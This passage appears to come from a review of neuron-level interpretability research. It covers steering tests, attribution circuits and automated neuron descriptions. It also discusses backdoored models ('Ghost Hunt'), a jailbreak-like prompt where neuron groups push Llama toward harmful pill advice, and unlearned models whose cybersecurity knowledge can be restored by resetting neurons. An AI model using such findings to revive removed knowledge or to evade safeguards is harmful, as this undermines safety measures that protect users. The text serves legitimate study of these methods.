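The other case study concerned "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

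Examining neurons helped show how unlearning had hidden the knowledge. In some models, unlearning had increased the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text by a factor of 3 to 50, which seems to suppress the answer shortly before the output. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models made with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity text shifted the residual stream mainly in one direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

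These experiments give stronger evidence about the neurons involved than a demonstration that those neurons can steer the model. The researchers reversed a specific change that training had made, tested the model on the questions the change had affected, and got the original answers back.

### One feature at five strengths

Steering can have effects that a feature's label doesn't predict. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce social biases with SAE features. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, the study found off-target effects and a mismatch between the contexts that activate a feature and the behavior it produces. It also found a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths, outside which the model's abilities suffered.

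Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how the effects of steering change with its strength. Their main example is the feature discussed earlier, labelled "AI self-disclaimer", in Qwen3-1.7B. They scaled its decoder vector to length 1 and added multiples of it to the residual stream at every token, including those in the prompt. The stream's average length is about 1,577 on the prompt and 840 on the reply. The table compares this feature with one labelled "humans creating art", for which they counted replies containing words about philosophy and the mind.

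| Feature and measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": replies with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The second feature behaves roughly as hoped, with its effect growing at higher strengths until the text begins to break down. For the disclaimer feature, a researcher who tried only one strength could reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose. At −1000 the disclaimers nearly disappear, which seems to confirm the label. But they also become much rarer at +500, where they should be more common if the label is right, and the text becomes contemplative instead.

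Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 had no repeated phrases and a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In the cleaner Gemma-2-2B case, every reply at −200 used the collective "we", up from 5.6%, and 88.9% passed the same check. But 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, so steering often added the new voice without removing the old behavior.

It's hard to say how often a steering run at one strength supports a label that a run at another strength would contradict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen using a rule they had fixed in advance, and found no other coherent switch. But even the disclaimer feature fails the rule, which they attribute to the text already being degraded at the strengths that change the model's style. The screen therefore couldn't have found many switches even if they existed, and the paper gives no estimate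 of how common they are.

In a more extreme example, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. These results show that the later layers of a language model can respond to more of the same direction with a completely different behavior. Ordinary neurons may not behave this way, since he optimized the vectors to do so.

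### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether features can stand in for one another, using the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When they pushed any one of the three down by 500, Qwen still wrote normal recipes and car-repair instructions. When they pushed down all three at once, Qwen sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with placeholders such as "Vc. 100+".

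An automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 replies. Pushing down three features at once moves the residual stream further than pushing down one, and the larger shift could itself have caused the placeholders. The three decoder vectors are nearly at right angles, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and pushing it down by 500 moves the stream by about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also tried 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which distorts the stream by about the same amount. Only 6 of those 2,400 replies had placeholders. On the recipe prompt alone, placeholders appeared in 4 of 12 replies with the three features and 2 of 400 with random directions.

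A control run tested whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect, using five other sets of three that are active on ordinary tasks. None of the 360 replies had placeholders, but between 8.3% and 54.2% were degenerate by the standard test, depending on the set, compared with 4.2% for the original three. By this measure, suppressing the other sets did more harm. The placeholder check looks for strings like those produced by suppressing the original three, so it shows that suppressing them causes a particular kind of damage.

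"Removing" a feature is also a loose description of this experiment. Ablating an inactive SAE feature would change nothing, but subtracting 500 times its decoder vector still changes the residual stream, and can leave it with a large negative amount of a feature whose activation is normally never below zero. The result is good evidence that effects can combine in ways single-feature tests miss, but weaker evidence that the model normally needs a "philosophy-of-mind" feature to write a recipe.

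Push size also explains much of the apparent difference between steering one feature and steering three. When all three features were turned up by 500, 88.9% of replies to the practical prompts contained philosophical words, compared with none when only the philosophy feature was turned up by 500. Turning up the philosophy feature alone by 1,000, which made the total distortion similar to that of the joint push, raised the figure to 55.6%.

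### The Neuron Persona Library

The *Neuron Persona Library* steered every neuron in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, both up and down. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 (3.9%) of its 884,736 final replies to "Who are you?". Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

Each push starts at a strength of 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. If the reply is incoherent, the strength drops to 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and the library keeps the coherent reply produced at the highest strength. The full run generated 1,891,603 replies, more than two per push. Since each push allows at most three retries, at least 38% of the pushes must have produced an incoherent reply at the starting strength.

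To see how these pushes compare with a neuron's normal work, suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 and a neuron's output vector has a length of 2. At an activation of 3, the neuron adds a vector of length 6. The library's strongest push adds one of length 125, which would require an activation of 62.5. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream, then

new length = √(100² + added length²)

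cosine with the original stream = 100 / new length

At the neuron's ordinary activation, the new length is 100.2 and the cosine is 0.998, so the stream hardly changes. With the library's push, the length is 160 and the cosine is 0.62. Later layers rescale the stream before using it, which shrinks everything that was already there, including the user's question, to 62% of its former size. The neuron's vector is then the largest part of those layers' input.

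This is why such a push tells us more about a direction than about the neuron's normal role. Later layers receive a mixture that would rarely if ever occur in ordinary text, and as the disclaimer feature shows, their response at one strength can't be assumed to hold at another. The formula also leaves out the neuron's reading weights, so two neurons in the same layer with parallel output vectors would get the same entry in the library, even if one fires on medical text and the other on computer code. Because the formula divides by the length of the output vector, a neuron that normally adds very little gets as big a push as one that adds a lot.

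Some of the effect might come from the size of the push alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's random directions distorted the smaller Qwen model almost exactly as much as the library's strongest push does in the example above, with a length ratio of 1.58 and a cosine of 0.64. The model mostly stayed on task, but its vocabulary was about a third less varied and it chose different topics. The library has no comparison with random directions, so it can't show how many personas to expect by chance. Most pushes don't produce one, which suggests that "I am a smallpox virus" depends on the particular vector. But with so many attempts, a few very strange answers would be likely even if the vectors meant nothing.

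The replies are also somewhat unstable. Under strong pushes, about a third of them change when the model processes the same prompt in a different batch, presumably because of rounding differences. Clear personas are more stable, with 536 out of 580 reappearing in three different batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the categories and persona names, and no human has checked them.

The library is still a good place to look for neurons worth studying. The reply to "Who are you?" can't show which texts activate the smallpox neuron or whether the neuron makes medical words more likely at its ordinary activations, but someone who finds the neuron in the library could check both.

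### Controls for a steering test

A steering test should therefore use several strengths in both directions, including some within the unit's natural range. For a gated neuron, this range includes negative activations. A simple way to set the range is to record the neuron's activations on a large sample of text and use their 1st and 99th percentiles.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) steered groups of neurons chosen by what they respond to. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several other models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits each statement describes. For each trait, they selected the 30% of neurons, in a layer or in the whole model, whose activations best distinguished its statements. They then set the activations of the neurons for one trait to their 99th percentile and those for another to their 1st.

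For some traits, the prediction of a probe reading the model's internal state switched to the intended trait in over 80% of cases. The trait the model named switched to the intended one in at most about half of cases, and sometimes switched to a trait that was neither the original nor the target. So changing even a large share of the neurons that respond to a concept may give limited control over the output. The activations in this test were also somewhat unnatural. Each neuron was set to a value it sometimes takes on its own, but ordinary text would hardly ever push nearly a third of a layer's neurons to their extremes at once.

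Steering a single neuron within its natural activation range may produce no detectable effect. This is useful to know before anyone bases a label on a large effect at high steering strength.

Steering along random directions shows how much of a result any push of the same size would produce. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, and it worked no better than random directions. Without that comparison, any backdoor that stopped working might have looked like evidence for the probe. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know about the backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

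For neurons, the output vectors of other neurons in the same layer are probably a stricter control, because the model itself writes in those directions. The judge-based output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues used other units in a similar way. The control should change the residual stream by the same amount as the steering it is compared with, since the same coefficient can produce changes of very different sizes for different vectors.

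The test also needs varied prompts, including some unrelated to the label. Without steering, Qwen gave disclaimers in most of its replies to questions such as "Are you sentient?" but in only 23% of replies to eight other introspective questions. Steering in either direction still lowered the rate on those eight questions, which makes the finding more convincing. Six of the seven placeholder failures were in recipes and tyre-changing instructions, so a test on conversation alone might have missed nearly all of them.

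Finally, the test needs to measure whether the text still makes sense, because a model that writes "hair" 20 times in a row gets the highest possible count of target words. Arad and colleagues discarded strengths that averaged more than three target tokens per text, then chose the strength that best balanced target tokens and fluency. Common automatic checks look for very short replies or the same word many times in a row, so they miss text that repeats whole phrases. One such check found no degenerate replies from the disclaimer feature at +500, although vocabulary there was less than half as varied as normal.

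Scoring steered text by its likelihood under the unsteered model can penalize successful steering, because a fluent reply in a new voice is also unlikely under that model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this score tended to be worse for genuine changes of style. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers, so a person, or at least a capable model, has to read the text.

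## What a neuron does in a particular context

A steering run shows what a model can do with a neuron's output vector. Attribution starts instead from the activation that the neuron already has on one prompt, and estimates how much that activation contributed to one output:

attribution = a × ∂logit / ∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation. The derivative is how much the chosen token's logit would change per unit of activation, including all effects through later layers on this prompt.

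The Ireland neuron invented earlier to illustrate the Jacobian lens raises "Dublin" by 4 per unit of activation on questions about capitals and has no effect on it elsewhere, so its average effect is 0.4 per unit. If its activation is 1.5 on a question about Ireland's capital, its attribution to "Dublin" is 6. In a report on Irish politics, the attribution is zero however strongly the neuron fires. Using the average effect would understate the attribution in the first case and overstate it in the second.

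Attribution can also show which later neurons pass the effect on. Suppose a later neuron has an activation of 3 on the capital question and an attribution of 7.5 to "Dublin", and the Ireland neuron contributes 1.8 of that activation. Then 60% of the later neuron's attribution, or 4.5, comes from the Ireland neuron. The Ireland neuron's total attribution is 6, so the remaining 1.5 reaches the output by other routes. Repeating this for every pair of important neurons gives an attribution graph, and the part of the graph responsible for a behavior is called a circuit.

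### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers have mostly traced circuits through SAE features or similar learned units because they assumed that circuits of plain neurons would be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks. The model reads an opening such as "The parents" and should give "are" a higher logit than "is".

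They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the lead of the right verb over the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the lead when every neuron is at its average. If the lead is normally 5, falls to 0 with every neuron at its average, and is 4.5 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, sets the circuit to its average and leaves the rest of the model alone. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the model can do the task without the circuit.

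With about 200 neurons, both measures were close to ideal, and according to the paper, about 100 are needed to control the model's choice. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. However, the test only covers the choice between two forms of the same verb, and setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. So these 100 or so neurons handle singular and plural, and the model needs many others to complete the sentence. The connections are also much more numerous than the neurons, with about 100,000 needed among the 1,000 strongest neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

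The circuits are small partly because of how Arora and colleagues computed attribution. An ordinary derivative measures an input's contribution poorly wherever the model's response is curved. For example, SiLU(1) is 0.73, but its slope there is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope gives more than the whole output. Their method, RelP, treats SiLU at that point as multiplication by a fixed 0.73. It also holds the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization step fixed, and when the model multiplies two numbers, as in a gated neuron, it halves the attribution passed back through each. The attributions then add up from layer to layer, and a single backward pass computes them all.

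This is a drawback for two of the neuron types discussed earlier. RelP should give almost no credit to an entropy neuron, which works by changing the final divisor, or to a neuron that works by switching an attention head off.

Representing MLP layers by their neurons mattered even more. Earlier studies had represented plain MLP layers by the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, and switching to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align its computations with single neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for a similar difference on theoretical grounds. Superposition means packing more concepts into a space than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular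 directions. Linsefors expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and traced a circuit for each. The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful Transluce labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

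They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and each change fit the group's supposed role. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital.

The groups resemble those that Anthropic researchers found in a different model with a different kind of unit, which makes the two-step account more credible. They are weaker evidence about labels in general, because these 23 neurons, 9% of the circuit, were chosen partly for their good labels. Even so, some of the labels describe the neuron's role only indirectly. The label of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un", and one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston.

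The strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group is neuron 8079 of layer 23 (L23/N8079), which has its effect when its activation is negative. Its label is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, and for most of the 50 questions, scaling this neuron alone was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. The model presumably still gets from the city to the state, but fails to get from the state to its capital when this neuron's activation is too weak.

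The label correctly describes where the neuron fires, and someone who knows that the answer comes right after "is" might even guess what the neuron does. But the label would fit equally well if the neuron only marked the sentence as being about geography, and in that case reducing its activation might not have changed the answer.

Huang and colleagues found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but their swap tests could easily miss one that makes the model say *some* capital, because its activation would be about the same for Austin as for Ottawa.

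### Describing causes and effects together

A circuit of 257 neurons is still too large to read by hand. Transluce's next system, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, introduced in April, groups and describes the neurons automatically. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes two lists:

- the input attribution, which is how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation;
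- the output contribution, which is how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

Both lists can include distant tokens, which most labelling pipelines leave out of their evidence. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next word was at an earlier position more than half the time.

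To group the neurons, ADAG compares the two lists separately and takes the harmonic mean of the similarities, counting negative ones as zero. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, their combined similarity is 0.45, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. If both respond to "Dallas" but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, their combined similarity is zero. A group labelled only by what activates it could easily include both of these neurons. With 64 groups, practically no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, while simpler clustering methods produced such pairs 10–23% of the time.

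Language models then write an input description and an output description for each group, and the two are scored separately. To score an output description, a simulator uses it to predict how much the group raises or lowers each candidate token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the group's real contributions. On eight groups that a person had put together for the Dallas question, the automatic input descriptions averaged 0.77 and an expert's averaged 0.78. The automatic output descriptions averaged 0.81 and the expert's averaged 0.65. The system could choose the best of 20 attempts by the same score, which probably raised its averages, but the output descriptions still had to predict an effect on the output.

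On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most groups had little effect when zeroed. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, much as scaling neuron 8079 did. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The group "not[southern capitals]" appears to suppress southern capitals, since zeroing it raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

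The labels held up less well in a second experiment, on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups, and then zeroed or doubled groups on the original prompt. These are the five groups they report:

| Group's label | Neurons | Harmful answers when zeroed | Harmful answers when doubled |
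|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 28% | 28% |
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are a success. Thirteen neurons that respond to "pills" account for much of the model's caution, and a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint pushes the model toward harmful answers. When the first group was zeroed, about a fifth of the answers were incoherent, but the rest still made sense.

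Removing the last two had the opposite effect from what their labels imply. Removing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing", which should have made them less common, doubled their frequency. Each figure comes from 50 answers, so a change from 28% to 38% could be noise, but these two effects are much too large to be.

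The "medication safety deflection" group contributed more on prompt variants where harmful answers were rarer, which agrees with its label. But that correlation didn't predict what happened when the researchers removed the group. Even a description based on a group's actual contributions to the output therefore needs to be tested by intervention.

### Goodfire's modes

ADAG describes what a group of neurons does on a chosen set of prompts. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to describe everything a single neuron does. They sort a neuron's firings in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into modes by clustering the subcircuits around it, so two texts on unrelated topics can fall into the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both.

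In the essay that the study accompanies, Cammarata gives an example of why this helps. A neuron for the *Titanic* in Qwen3-32B seemed to fire in several unrelated contexts as well. Many of those firings turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. This is the same situation as with the "John" neuron.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. For example, the *Titanic* neuron also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so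 it's reasonable to concentrate on those, but doing so makes neurons look simpler than they would over their whole range.

AI agents write the descriptions after running experiments on the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report three results for them:

- Detection: a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text.
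- Simulation: a model predicts the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these in place of the real ones recovers 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- Synthesis: a model writes text from the description that makes the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The synthesis result is the most impressive of the three, because a vague description would be unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of real text. The detection result is weaker than it sounds, because random text contains few near misses. It also wouldn't make the description a reliable filter. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where the neuron fires strongly and 95% of the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag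 4,995.

All three results are about when the neuron fires, which is obvious for detection and synthesis. Simulation also involves the model's output, but like ablation scoring, it doesn't test whether the description mentions the neuron's effect. The agents' descriptions draw on a neuron's role in later computation, but a description that got this role wrong could still do well on all of these measures. Having a judge use the description to predict which tokens become more likely when the neuron is amplified would come closer to testing whether it gets the role right. ADAG's output score is a version of this test for groups of neurons and a narrow set of prompts.

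### Results from one model and one body of text

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single, unusual model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and a shared expert also processes every token. Goodfire found that the model can lose 92.2% of its neuron activations, but that figure covers only the chosen experts, where the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons were kept. The shared expert was left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

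As in Gemma 3, larger models in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models that inneratom-ai tested needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Qwen3, for example, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000 per token.

The router may also partly explain why the neurons look so selective. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models were unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. So a description such as "fires on chemical names" might hold only among the tokens that reach the expert. This check hasn't yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

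Part of Goodfire's reply was already in Cammarata's essay, which reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including models with trillions of parameters. The 90% estimate comes from a dense model. But inneratom-ai has so far repeated only the sparsity measurements, so nobody outside Goodfire has tested the modes or the agents' descriptions. A labelling study to check the 90% figure is planned.

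A different objection concerns the text. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an explanation is valuable if it predicts behavior in new situations, and a minimum test is whether it tells you more than reading the prompt would. The post lists kinds of text on which the methods should also work:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
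- gibberish;
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other text that training has given special weight;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The synthesised texts are a partial answer, since they show that descriptions apply beyond the corpus, but they were still written to match the descriptions. A user would want to know whether the neuron also fires on a jailbreak that doesn't match its description, and what effect it has there. The pills experiment did cover a jailbreak, and attribution showed how much depends on the word "ridiculous", which a reader of the prompt would be unlikely to guess. But ADAG generated its descriptions from variants of the same prompt, so they may not hold for other prompts.

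### Other neurons, other prompts

Goodfire's essay also tests Qwen3-32B on a riddle about *The Lion King*, which the model answers with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons found in an attribution graph changed the answer to "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. When 18 random neurons were removed instead, the probability stayed at 0.91. The 18 neurons from the graph may therefore be how the model arrives at the answer.

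Yavuz used this example in his study of smaller models, where he patched groups of 12 neurons with activations from the first step of a two-step question. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all his questions, separate subsets that each worked alone were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn.

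The groups transferred well to rephrased questions, where the subsets ranked in almost the same order of effect as on the original (correlations of 0.97 or 0.98). They transferred badly to different two-step questions, where applying a group typically reduced the right answer's lead by 9–18%. On the group's own question, the reduction was more than 150%, which put the other answer clearly ahead.

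Good transfer to new questions doesn't guarantee that neurons carry a question's content either. Zeroing the 12 neurons that Yavuz found for capitals in Qwen3-0.6B cut the lead by 24% on ten questions he hadn't used to choose them. Neuron 692 of layer 14 had the largest effect on each of the original ten questions. Yet the activations of these 12 neurons barely differed from one capital to another.

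Whether this is a problem depends on what the description claims. Neuron 8079 in Llama works across most of the capital questions, which is expected if its role is to make the model say a capital. The same result would count against a description that tied the neuron to Austin. For claims like that, Yavuz recommends a control that uses activations from other questions rather than random neurons, which will nearly always have less effect than neurons chosen for their large effect.

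A circuit can also contain redundant parts and still explain a behavior well. In the subject-verb tasks, setting the 200 or so neurons to their average values removed almost all of Llama's preference for the right verb. This means the rest of the model had no complete backup for them, though there may well have been backups within the 200.
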